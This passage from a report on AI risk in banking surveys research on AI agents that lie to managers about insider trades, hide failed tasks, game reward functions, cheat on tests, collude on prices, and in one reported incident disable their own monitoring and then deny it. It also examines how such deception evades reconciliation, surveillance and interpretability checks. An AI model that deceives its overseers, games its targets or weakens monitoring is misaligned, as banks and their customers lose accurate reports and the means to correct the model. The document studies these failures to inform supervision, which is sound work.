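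Across 14,000 runs, single agents traded on the tip 35.4% of the time. In 90.8% of those cases the agent's report concealed the tip, and 96.5% of the agents that did this continued to conceal it when questioned. Overall, 31% of runs ended with a false answer to the manager. In one of them, a Llama model wrote in its private reasoning that it needed "to formulate a deceptive response", then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted "strong upward potential". Runs ended with a false answer 7% of the time under the ethical instructions and 60% of the time under the ruthless ones, which expressly permitted deception for profit.

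Other researchers found much less deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a compressed Llama model on 149 prompts built from the same scenario, and the model refused most of them. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) simulated a trading firm in which two AI traders reported their positions to an AI manager that could not see what they held. The traders misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions when a false report could gain them nothing, and in only 4 of 1,200 when the manager divided up capital based on the reports.

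Zhang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B for every role. The same model, acting alone in the insider-trading scenario, traded on the tip and lied about it to the end in 23.5% of runs. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the traders in the simulated firm had done nothing they needed to hide. A model's rate of honesty depends so heavily on the situation that a bank cannot treat it as fixed.

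The most systematic test of such situations, *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gave nine newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair share the same facts, tools and requirements, but one adds an inducement to deceive. The researchers drew on theories of human fraud, including a 1953 study of embezzlers, and used four kinds of inducement: pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflicting goals. In one example of opportunity, the office system checks only that all the attachments are present and accepts the agent's statement that it has reviewed them.

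In scenarios from finance and organisational management, the models deceived in 72.7% of the tasks with an inducement, more than 50 percentage points above the rate without one. In long, multi-step tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate rose from 1.5% without an inducement to 47.8% with one, so a bank that tested it only without inducements would have found almost no deception.

The researchers chose these conditions to bring out deception, so 72.7% is not a forecast for a working bank. But the inducements are fairly ordinary, since banks have deadlines, targets and reports that nobody checks. Blatant temptation also seems less dangerous than subtle temptation. When the researchers raised the number of inducements facing Claude Opus 5 from one to four, its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, largely because it refused more often.

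Agents can also deceive users who did nothing to encourage it. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmless instructions for simple jobs such as reading, writing and searching, but broke something the agents needed, such as a download tool. Some agents hid the failure instead of reporting it. The same conditions could easily arise by accident at a bank, for instance if a data feed went down overnight.

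In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents weakened internal safety monitoring during routine coding tasks. One of the agents then falsely told its user that it had not done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" form of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Even if the motive was benign, such a false denial would matter to a bank because staff who believed it would keep relying on the weakened monitoring.

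### Misled customers and a misled bank

The rules work reasonably well when an AI system misleads customers, since Britain's Consumer Duty applies whatever the cause. The Basel rules on operational losses also have a category for harm to clients that covers "unintentional or negligent" failures, so a bank can record compensation there without deciding whether the system deceived anyone.

It is less clear whether a rule applies when an AI system misleads the bank itself. In the first section's example, a trading assistant reports a hedge it never placed. The market moves and the unhedged position loses money, but no customer is affected. British supervisors could rely on a bank's general duty to manage risk effectively and, for larger banks, on SS1/23. American supervisors could rely on a bank's general duty to operate safely and, for national banks, on the OCC's framework for examiners.

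These general duties cover a bank deceived by its own AI system, in the sense that supervisors could use them against the bank. The FSA and FINMA could still have penalised UBS for weak controls if software, rather than Adoboli, had invented the trades.

The general duties cover only the bank's failure to notice the deception. They do not require anyone to look for deception, and a supervisor will usually apply them only after a large loss. The new British incident rules are unlikely to bring earlier warning, because a false report that stays inside the bank would not count as an incident. A supervisor would have to turn to the classification of operational losses for a category that describes the deception itself.

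### Finding a category for the loss

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA means risk-weighted assets) sorts operational losses into seven event types. The table applies each type to the false hedge.

| Event type | What it covers | Does the false hedge fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts intended to defraud or to get round the law or company policy, involving at least one internal party | It describes the conduct best, but requires intent and an internal party |
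| External fraud | Similar acts by a third party | Only if an outsider had taken control of the assistant |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment or safety law, and discrimination | No |
| Clients, products and business practices | Failures in duties to specific clients, and flaws in products | Hardly; "model errors" appears here, but as a flaw in a product |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism and vandalism | No |
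| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of hardware, software, telecommunications and utilities | Only if something had broken down |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing of transactions, and poor management of processes | Probably, as "model / system misoperation" |

The false hedge resembles Adoboli's invented trades, which fit internal fraud easily. The assistant's conduct arguably qualifies too, because the definition refers to "acts of a type intended to defraud", and inventing a hedge is that type of act whoever does it. But the word "intentional" appears again beside the category's closest examples, and "internal party" most naturally means a member of staff. If a trader had told the assistant to invent the hedge, the loss would be internal fraud by the trader, but without such an instruction, a bank would have trouble identifying the internal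 party.

Calling it a system failure has the opposite problem. The servers stayed up, the software ran and the assistant delivered its report on time.

That leaves execution, delivery and process management, a broad category that includes data-entry errors, missed deadlines and "other task misperformance". Most banks would probably put the loss there, but it fits poorly. The category has an entry for inaccurate external reports that cause a loss, but none for inaccurate internal ones, and the false hedge was an internal report. A bank could therefore classify the loss, but no entry would describe what happened. The classification lacks this concept, but the rules as a whole do not, since supervisors can still rely on the general duties.

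Supervisors could fill the gap without deciding whether software has intentions. In DecepEval, Xu and colleagues count behaviour as deceptive if it is directed at a goal and misrepresents either the information available to the agent or the actual state of affairs. A bank could apply much the same test using its own logs. If the trading system had shown the assistant that no hedge existed, and the assistant reported one because that satisfied its instruction to stay within limits, the report was deceptive. If the trading system had wrongly confirmed the hedge, the report was mistaken but not deceptive.

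### Whether the label matters

For capital, the label on a loss largely does not matter as long as the bank records the loss. The Basel calculation adds up a bank's operational losses of every type, so €100 million of misoperation counts as much as €100 million of fraud.

To see how much it counts for, suppose a bank has a business indicator of €4.2 billion. The Basel percentages turn this into a business indicator component, B, of €600 million. Suppose also that the bank's operational losses have averaged €40 million a year over ten years. The loss component, L, is fifteen times that average, which is also €600 million. The multiplier is

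ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ B)^0.8),

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. When L and B are equal the multiplier is 1, so the bank's capital requirement for operational risk is €600 million.

Suppose an AI system has hidden a loss of €100 million. When the bank finds the loss and enters it in its accounts, the ten-year total rises from €400 million to €500 million and the yearly average to €50 million. L becomes €750 million, the multiplier rises to about 1.07, and the requirement goes up by about €42 million, on top of the €100 million the bank has already lost. Because of the logarithm, the requirement grows more slowly than the loss. A hidden loss of €1 billion, ten times as large, would add about €295 million, or seven times as much.

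A loss does not raise the bank's capital requirement while it stays hidden. The Basel calculation uses the date a loss enters the accounts, not the date it began, so an AI system that conceals a loss for three years also keeps the requirement too low for three years.

In many countries the loss would not change the requirement even after the bank discovered it, because supervisors there have fixed the multiplier at 1. Australia and the European Union have done so, while Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count past losses, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an industry association for operational risk. Britain's final rules, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), fix the multiplier at 1 from January 2027.

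American rules are less settled. The ORX tracker lists a 2024 proposal to leave loss history out of the calculation. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes proposals from March 2026, one of which would give the largest banks a single method for calculating their capital.

The British authority gave several reasons for ignoring past losses in the formula. Rare, very large losses are poor predictors of other rare losses, and old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes. Both points apply to AI. A bank may have retired the model that hid the €100 million, in which case the loss is weak evidence about the replacement model but better evidence about the bank's controls, which may not have changed. The authority can still take account of this evidence through Pillar 2A, the part of the capital requirement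 it sets for each firm separately, but only if a supervisor understands what went wrong.

The label a bank gives a loss can determine whether the loss is counted. Under Basel rules, banks must group all losses with a common root cause into a single event, and the €20,000 threshold applies to the whole event. Suppose one vendor's agent, used on fifty desks, hides failed tasks and costs each desk €10,000. A bank that recognises the common cause records one loss of €500,000. If each desk instead files its loss as a miscommunication or an accounting error, each loss falls below the threshold and the bank need not count any of them.

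A poor label can also let a loss drop out of the record too early. With its supervisor's approval, a bank may exclude a past loss that is no longer relevant to its risks, and it might ask to do so after switching off the agent responsible. The supervisor is supposed to consider whether the same cause could occur elsewhere in the bank. If the loss is labelled "system misoperation", that would seem impossible because the system no longer exists, even if the actual cause was deception by a model that four other departments still use, which clearly could happen again.

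The Basel Committee has already dealt with a similar problem in climate-related losses, which can fall under several event types and range from storm damage to lawsuits over misleading "green" products. In 2022 the Committee kept its seven event types and suggested that banks flag such losses in their databases. A flag for losses in which an AI system misreported its own work would be just as simple and would let supervisors compare cases across banks, but it would miss any deception that caused no loss.

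### Controls built for dishonest staff

To catch dishonest employees, banks divide up tasks, compare records, watch trades and messages, and encourage staff to report wrongdoing, instead of relying on loss records. Some of these controls would work just as well on an AI system, but others depend on the employee being a person with something to lose.

Reconciliation carries over best to AI systems, because it reveals a mismatch between two records whether a person or a program caused it. The assistant's invented hedge would create a mismatch, as Adoboli's trades did, because no counterparty would have a record of it. Reconciliation works only if the agent cannot write to both records.

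DecepEval provides some support for this. Under inducement, deception was least common in software engineering (37.2%), where the agents faced explicit specifications and tests that could expose a false claim. The comparison is only suggestive, because coding tasks differ from financial ones in many other ways, and 37.2% is still high.

Reconciliation has a serious weakness, however. In the insider-trading experiment, the agent bought the shares it said it had bought, at the price it reported, so every record would have matched. It lied about why it bought them, and banks have no second record of an agent's reasons.

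Surveillance may help here, because a bank can log everything an AI agent reads, which it could never do with a human trader. If the log shows that the agent received a tip about a merger minutes before buying the shares, compliance staff have good grounds to investigate, regardless of what the agent says about its algorithms. They would still have to infer why the agent bought them, but from better evidence than they usually have about people.

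Surveillance that looks for suspicious words is less promising. In the firm that Zhang and colleagues simulated, only 0.3% of the manager's messages contained phrases threatening to take capital away from a trader. Yet when the firm's founder attached consequences to poor performance, the manager divided the capital much less equally between the two traders. Searching only for threatening phrases would have missed this change, so the researchers advise monitoring the allocations as well as the messages.

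Looking inside the model does not yet solve the problem either. DeLeeuw and colleagues examined internal model features that other software had labelled as related to deception. These features rarely became active when the models lied in a game, and turning them up or down did not stop the lying. Unlabelled patterns did separate the insider-trading prompts that led to a trade from those that led to a refusal, but the researchers call their results preliminary. When a model gives false reasons, the gap is mainly the lack of a method for detecting them.

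Segregation of duties means that no one person can carry out a transaction from start to finish. The trader who makes a deal does not also confirm, record or pay for it. Part of this carries over easily to AI agents, since a bank can give an agent permission to trade but not to change the ledger, and software permissions are often stricter than office customs. The OpenAI incidents suggest applying the same principle to monitoring, so that an agent cannot switch off the system that watches it.

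But segregation of duties also works because the second person is independent of the first. A settlement clerk has no share in the trader's bonus and may go to prison for helping to hide a fraud. Two copies of one model have no such difference in incentives and may well share the same weaknesses.

Onyame and colleagues also ran the insider-trading scenario with teams of three agents. One gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the decision and reported to the manager. Sustained deception rose from 31% of runs with single agents to 62% with teams. The increase was largest, from 9% to 80%, in runs where the firm's survival was at stake and the instructions were ethical.

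All three agents worked towards the same goal and none had the job of checking the others, so this was not a test of segregation of duties. It does show that dividing a task among agents does not by itself create a check. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, recommend independent monitoring and a deliberate mix of components, from simple rule-based programs to agents. They also point out that finance depends heavily on a small number of vendors' models, which makes real independence harder to achieve. An ordinary program that compares two numbers may often be the best check on an AI trader.

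Whistleblowing carries over to AI agents less well than the other safeguards. It depends on a colleague who sees something wrong, cares about it and has a safe way to report it. If agents take over a whole team's work, there may be no such colleague. Staff who still work alongside an agent can report it, but they see less of what it does than they would see of a human colleague's work. A bank could tell its agents to report one another, but the behaviour of the three-agent teams gives little reason to rely on that.

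All these controls rely on the threat of punishment. An employee who lies to the bank may lose a job or a bonus or, like Adoboli, spend several years in prison. An AI system has no job, bonus or freedom to lose, yet the threat of getting caught still had some effect. When the prompt described a high risk of getting caught, single agents traded on the tip in 22.1% of runs, against 45.4% when the risk was low. Among the agents that did trade, though, the share that hid the reason was almost the same, at 89.3% and 88.2%, so the warning did not make their reports more honest.

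Banks should be careful about relying even on this effect. It came from words in a prompt, and a system that behaves well because it expects to be caught may behave differently when it expects to go unnoticed. The same problem affects validation. Threats can also increase deception. Xu and colleagues found that pressure, such as a warning that the agent might be replaced if it missed a deadline, made every model they tested more deceptive.

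Developers can retrain the system, a remedy that no employer has. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and then used a smaller honest model to guide each one further. Sustained deception fell from 31% to 6% of runs for single agents and from 62% to 15% for teams. A bank that buys its models would normally have to ask the vendor to do this.

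Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found that training can also make a model dishonest in unrelated areas when as little as 1–5% of the data is flawed. A bank that adapts a model using its own sales letters or trading notes would therefore need to check them for misleading passages first, which fraud departments don't normally do.

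## What if the system hits its target by the wrong means?

An AI system can report its work truthfully and still do harm if the target the bank set differs from what the bank wants. Suppose a bank has an AI agent answer calls from customers who want to close their accounts, and rewards it for every caller who stays. The agent can solve callers' problems, or it can lose their forms and keep them on hold until they give up. Both earn the reward, and the agent's report of how many customers stayed would be accurate either way.

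### How a score and a goal come apart

The bank's true objective, U, is what the agent's work is worth to the bank after refunds, complaints and fines. The score it rewards, R, is the number of callers who stay. The bank knows R by the evening but may not know U for months.

Suppose 100 customers call, and thirty of them have a problem that the agent could fix. A customer who stays because the agent fixed the problem is worth £50 to the bank. One who stays because the agent got in the way costs it £40. If the agent keeps h customers by helping them and b by blocking them, then

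R = h + b

U = 50h − 40b.

An agent that helps all thirty scores 30 and earns the bank £1,500. After that it can raise its score only by blocking callers. If it blocks sixty of the other seventy, its score reaches 90 and U falls to −£900. R rises throughout, while U peaks at a score of 30 and turns negative at 68.

U might never rise. If helping a customer takes ten minutes and blocking one takes two, the agent can score six points an hour by helping or thirty by blocking. A system that learns by trial and error may well find the faster method first.

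Skalse and colleagues formally defined the problem in 2022, and *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) applies their definition to finance. A proxy is "hackable" if the system could change its behaviour in a way that raises its proxy score but serves the true objective less well. Without restrictive assumptions, most pairs of proxy and true objective are hackable in principle, so a bank can't expect to find an unhackable proxy just by thinking harder.

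Changing the score can help, but only partly. Suppose the agent gains one point for each customer it blocks, the bank deducts points for each complaint, and a quarter of blocked customers complain. Blocking no longer raises the agent's score once the deduction exceeds four points per complaint. But the agent can now also gain by making complaints harder to file. If only one blocked customer in ten manages to complain, the deduction has to exceed ten points.

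### Do current systems do this?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that a grader, usually automated, scores highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether this teaches a model to seek the grader's approval instead of doing what its developer wants. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

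Researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, because a capable model might recognise the test if they simply told it what its grader liked. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

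A copy of the model from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader had therefore grown from 16 percentage points to 78. These were unreleased versions of an old model, and the tests mostly involved code, so the numbers do not transfer to a bank's agents. The increase is still worrying because developers keep adding more of this kind of training.

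The newest commercial models nonetheless cheat less than their predecessors on at least one broad test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

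Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan ran each scenario only five times, so the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

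Better grading may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI listed changes to its grading during reinforcement learning as one reason GPT-6 Astra, a slightly earlier model, was better aligned than its predecessor.

Other tests are less reassuring. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that all five models the UK AI Security Institute examined had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark, against Gray Swan's 4.1% for each. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said it was a test of behaviour. Peralice calls the work tentative, but a bank choosing a model from a public ranking should expect the cheating rate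 in its own use to differ from the published one.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible checks would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

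That last result should worry a bank whose agents share a log of past cases. If a compliance officer finds a bad method and marks it as forbidden in the log, this may draw the agents' attention to it. It would probably be safer to delete the example from the log and keep a copy where only people can read it.

Cheating is hard to detect. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detection usually relies on human inspection or on other AI models as judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the test environment so that software can record whenever an agent uses one. A bank could do the same by leaving a fake shortcut in a test version of its payments system. This measures how often a model cheats when given the chance, but it can't reveal a loophole that nobody at the bank has thought of.

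### What supervisors learned from sales targets

In the retention example, the Consumer Duty already requires the bank to ensure that customers face no unreasonable barriers to leaving. The Duty's outcome monitoring could catch the blocking with a simple phone survey. The agent had blocked sixty of the ninety customers who stayed, so if the bank rang thirty of the ninety a month later and asked whether they had meant to stay, about twenty would say no.

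Running that check wouldn't require understanding the agent's training, or even knowing that the agent was an AI system. The check works because the agent gains nothing from the survey. If the bank started rewarding the agent for good survey answers, the survey would become another proxy, and the agent might learn which customers to coach.

Supervisors have already seen human staff hit targets by the wrong means. In December 2013 the FCA fined two banks in the Lloyds group £28 million over sales incentives that pressured advisers to hit targets. One adviser sold insurance products to himself, his wife and a colleague to avoid demotion. The sales met the target but gave the bank no evidence of customer demand.

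British and American supervisors responded to cases like this, and to the 2008 financial crisis, with rules and guidance on incentives. Firms must manage the risk that a bonus scheme encourages mis-selling. Under American guidance from 2010, banks should balance incentive pay against the risks employees take to earn it. Large British banks must hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years and be able to reclaim them.

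Holding back a bonus makes sense for AI systems too. A bank could withhold the retention agent's reward until six months after the call, and grant it only for customers who had stayed and not complained. R would then match U more closely, but the agent would learn much more slowly. Reclaiming a bonus has no real equivalent, since the agent has already learned from the reward.

But these rules govern what firms pay people. A reward function, the formula that turns an AI system's results into a score, serves the same purpose as a bonus scheme but is not pay, so it falls outside them. The rules still cover the manager whose own bonus depends on the retention rate, and who therefore has little reason to ask how the agent achieves it.

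### The London Whale

A bank's own risk limits can also become targets. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office traded them in London, where rivals called the trader Bruno Iksil "the London Whale" because his positions were so large. A JPMorgan task force and a US Senate subcommittee published long accounts of the losses in early 2013.

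JPMorgan limited the office's risk using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day, excluding the very worst days. In January 2012 the office went over its limit. The bank approved a new VaR model that the office itself had developed, instead of reducing the office's positions, and on 27 January the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The positions kept growing, from $51 billion in face value at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March.

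Part of the fall in VaR came from simple mistakes. The model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied figures by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the market appeared to move half as much as it did. In May JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

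In this case, U was low risk and R was low measured risk. The task force described the spreadsheet problems as errors, and they need not have been deliberate. With the office over its limit, an error that doubled VaR would have prompted a search for its cause, but one that halved VaR helped bring the office back under the limit, so it survived. Training similarly keeps whatever behaviour raised the score, whether or not anyone meant it to.

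The 2011 American guidance on models already called for independent validation. The OCC had also received the bank's reports that the office was breaching its limits, and the Senate subcommittee criticised the OCC for failing to investigate. As with UBS a year earlier, the concept and the test existed, but the supervisor did not pursue the matter until after the loss. In September 2013 four British and American authorities fined JPMorgan a total of about $920 million.

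### Trading models that learn to collude

JPMorgan's people knew what their traders were buying, but in April 2025 the Bank of England described a future in which trading models act with more autonomy and their managers know less. Such models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. They might also learn to collude or manipulate prices without the human manager's "intention or awareness".

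Simulations suggest that the collusion part is realistic. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market where a few speculators receive a private signal of an asset's value. They trade alongside other investors, some of whom buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price. Each speculator is an algorithm that learns by trial and error. The algorithms cannot communicate, do not know who else is trading, and are rewarded only for their own profit.

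The researchers first calculated how the speculators would trade if they competed and if they acted as a cartel. Competitors trade aggressively on their signals, which moves the price quickly and leaves each of them with a modest profit. Members of a cartel trade less aggressively, so the price moves less and together they earn more. Across a wide range of simulated markets, the algorithms settled on less aggressive trading than competitors would and earned more.

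The algorithms learned to collude in two ways, one of which occurs when there is little random trading. The last price then reveals whether any of them traded aggressively. They learned to trade cautiously after a calm price and aggressively after a sharp move, which punishes any algorithm that stops cooperating. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

In noisier markets the algorithms colluded through "artificial stupidity". Hard trading sometimes loses money through bad luck, and an algorithm that takes such a loss stops trading hard, so it never gets the further results that would correct its low estimate of the strategy. Good luck distorts the estimate more briefly, because the algorithm repeats the lucky trade and the results soon average out. Over time all the algorithms stop trading hard, which makes them all more profitable.

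Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. He is right about the language and about current law, but that does not make other investors any better off, since they still trade at prices that carry less information.

A stronger doubt is whether simulations of simple algorithms are good evidence about real firms. These algorithms need long and costly training, and a live market changes before the training ends. Large language models avoid this problem because their developers have already trained them.

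Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two large language models set prices for rival firms selling similar products. After each round, each model received every price and its own firm's sales. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit, and they did not mention cooperation or reveal that the rival was also a computer. The two models could not exchange messages. They quickly arrived at prices well above the competitive level, and an August 2026 update of the study found the same with GPT-5.2.

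Small changes in wording had a large effect. One set of instructions repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could sell more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. In the standard version of this market, each item costs 1 to make. Competing firms charge about 1.47, while a monopolist charges about 1.92 and earns roughly 50% more profit.

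To test why, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. The instructions had not warned against price wars.

Two banks that each used a language model to set their savings rates could end up paying savers less without anyone at either bank having decided to. The Consumer Duty's rules on value might not catch this, because a firm often judges its prices partly by comparing them with its rivals'. If the rivals' savings rates have also fallen, the comparison won't show a problem.

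### Effect, intent and agreement

If a trading model misbehaves without being told to, whether the law applies depends on what an authority has to prove. Suppose a model learns that a burst of selling late in the day triggers other firms' automatic sales, and that it can then buy back at a lower price. Its managers asked only for profit within set limits.

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trading that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that fixes the price at an artificial level. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The article expressly includes algorithmic strategies, and an authority does not have to show that anyone intended the effect. A firm can defend itself by showing that it traded for legitimate reasons and in line with accepted market practice, but showing only that its model generated the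 trades is unlikely to be enough.

European rules on algorithmic trading, which Britain inherited, also require firms to test, before any harm occurs, that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner or contribute to disorderly markets. "Unintended" behaviour describes specification gaming quite well, although the drafters were probably thinking of software bugs.

American law depends more on the state of mind behind a trade. The main securities fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires an intent to deceive or manipulate, though most courts accept recklessness. Spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders, requires an intent to cancel the order before anyone accepts it. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring some fraud cases on negligence alone, but these concern the offer and sale of securities.

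The London Whale trades show how broadly regulators can apply a recklessness standard. On 29 February 2012, JPMorgan sold more than $7 billion of one credit index, much of it within three hours, while the value of its remaining position depended on that day's price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, treated the selling as reckless use of a manipulative device, so it did not have to prove that the bank meant to create an artificial price. JPMorgan paid $100 million.

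A firm that released a profit-seeking model without checking it for manipulative strategies might be reckless in the same sense. If the firm tested carefully and missed one, it probably would not be reckless, and the fraud rules would then not apply. American supervisors could still criticise the firm's controls, but they would struggle to call the trading itself unlawful.

| Rule | What an authority must show | Does it cover a result nobody intended? |
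|---|---|---|
| UK and EU market abuse regulations | A misleading signal or an artificial price | Yes |
| UK criminal offence of creating a misleading impression | Intent to create the impression | No |
| US Rule 10b-5 | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Only if people were reckless in using the model |
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the order | Hardly |
| US, UK and EU laws on collusion | An agreement or some coordination between firms | No |

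Collusion is the widest gap because the effect-based rules don't cover it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. European and British competition law also covers looser "concerted practices", but these still involve some contact between firms. Rivals who merely watch each other's prices and respond are acting legally, and this is all the algorithms did in both sets of experiments.

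The market abuse rules also wouldn't catch the speculators that Dou and colleagues simulated, because the rules have no concept that covers what those algorithms did. The algorithms placed real orders based on true information but made them smaller, and no rule obliges an investor to trade more.

Prosecutors may test the limits of the law. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who told a conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He meant that a company must understand its pricing technology. But a company whose model raised prices unprompted has not necessarily made an agreement with anyone.

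Changing the law would not be enough without a way to recognise the offence. Dou and colleagues designed their market, so they knew what competition in it would look like. A supervisor looking at real prices doesn't know this, and high profits might come from skill or luck rather than collusion. Kurshan and colleagues propose that regulators run their own AI agents on anonymised data from many firms to look for collusive patterns. That would at least let regulators see several firms at once, which no bank's compliance department can do.

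### Reviewing the reward function

Aldridge and Krawciw suggest that firms review an AI system's reward function as rigorously as any other risk policy before the system goes live. Their evidence that firms don't already do so is thin, though the proposal doesn't depend on it. The evidence includes an informal LinkedIn poll in which 88% of respondents had no working governance framework for agents, and regulatory filings in which 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy on it.

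The example of fraud detection shows why a formula can amount to a policy. A bank's model estimates the probability, p, that a card payment is fraudulent, and someone has to decide what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed fraud counts as £100 and a wrongly declined payment as £1, the model should decline a payment whenever 100p exceeds 1 − p, or when p is above about 1%. If a wrongly declined payment counts as £10 instead, the threshold rises to about 9%.

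The £1 penalty for a wrong refusal determines how many honest customers have their card refused at a till. It may also determine which ones, because a model penalised so lightly for wrong refusals can end up refusing some ethnic groups far more often, even without using any data on ethnicity. A junior analyst could easily be the person who chooses that figure, although a bank would never let one set its lending policy alone.

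The existing rules allow such a review for conventional models. Validators who examine a model's design and assumptions under SR 26-2 or SS1/23 can and should ask what it optimises. As in the retention example, the most useful question is probably how the system could raise its score without doing what we want. A group of experienced call-centre staff would think of the lost forms within minutes.

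A review of this kind would not have stopped the collusion. The algorithms that Dou and colleagues tested were rewarded for their own trading profit, an ordinary objective that a risk committee would probably have approved. Aldridge and Krawciw accept that a review of intent cannot reveal coordination that nobody instructed. A bank could learn more by running several copies of its pricing agent against each other in a simulated market where it knows the competitive price, and comparing that price with the one the agents settle on.

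When a bank buys in a language model, the vendor has already chosen the rewards that shaped it, and the bank may never see them. The bank controls only the instructions it writes on top, and Fish and colleagues showed that a few harmless-looking words there can change prices substantially. A reviewer could not have told which version was worse by reading the instructions, so the bank would have to test each version, and test again whenever someone edits a line. At JPMorgan, the office that was over its limit built the model that brought it back under, so approval should rest with someone whose own results do not depend on the outcome of the tests.

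## What if a model can do things nobody approved or tested?

Even an independent approver can judge only what somebody has described. Banks approve a model for a stated use, and the approval file contains little about what else the model could do. That caused few problems with credit-scoring models, which can only produce a score. But a language model can attempt any task someone can put into words, and nobody, including its developer, has a complete list of the tasks it would do well.

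### How banks approve a model and control changes

Suppose a large British bank wants to use the model from the earlier example, which summarises complaints. Each complaint file includes the customer's payment records. The bank falls under SS1/23, the statement on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

Under the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks*, inventory, testing and validation start from a clear statement of the model's purpose. The inventory records the intended use, how actual use compares with it, and the conditions under which the bank expects the model to perform acceptably. After the validators report, a committee or a named individual approves the model.

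After launch, the bank also checks whether staff have started using the model for something else, and validators review it again periodically, usually less thoroughly than the first time. If the model changes materially, the bank tests it again, comparing outputs from before and after the change with actual outcomes. The PRA extends this to models that adapt by themselves, where small changes can add up over time. The PRA has updated its statement, *SS1/23*, since these terms took effect, according to a notice on the statement's rulebook page.

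The American process for conventional models is looser. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how extensively a model changes. A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose considers further analysis of the new use. The consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that the agencies also dropped the annual review of models, although banks may keep it for the most important ones.

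Every step assumes that the bank can list what the model does. Developers and validators test the model for the uses in the purpose statement. The PRA defines a model's "operating boundaries" by the range of data behind its estimates. That range is informative for a mortgage model built when interest rates were between 1% and 6%, but it excludes almost nothing for a language model trained on much of the internet.

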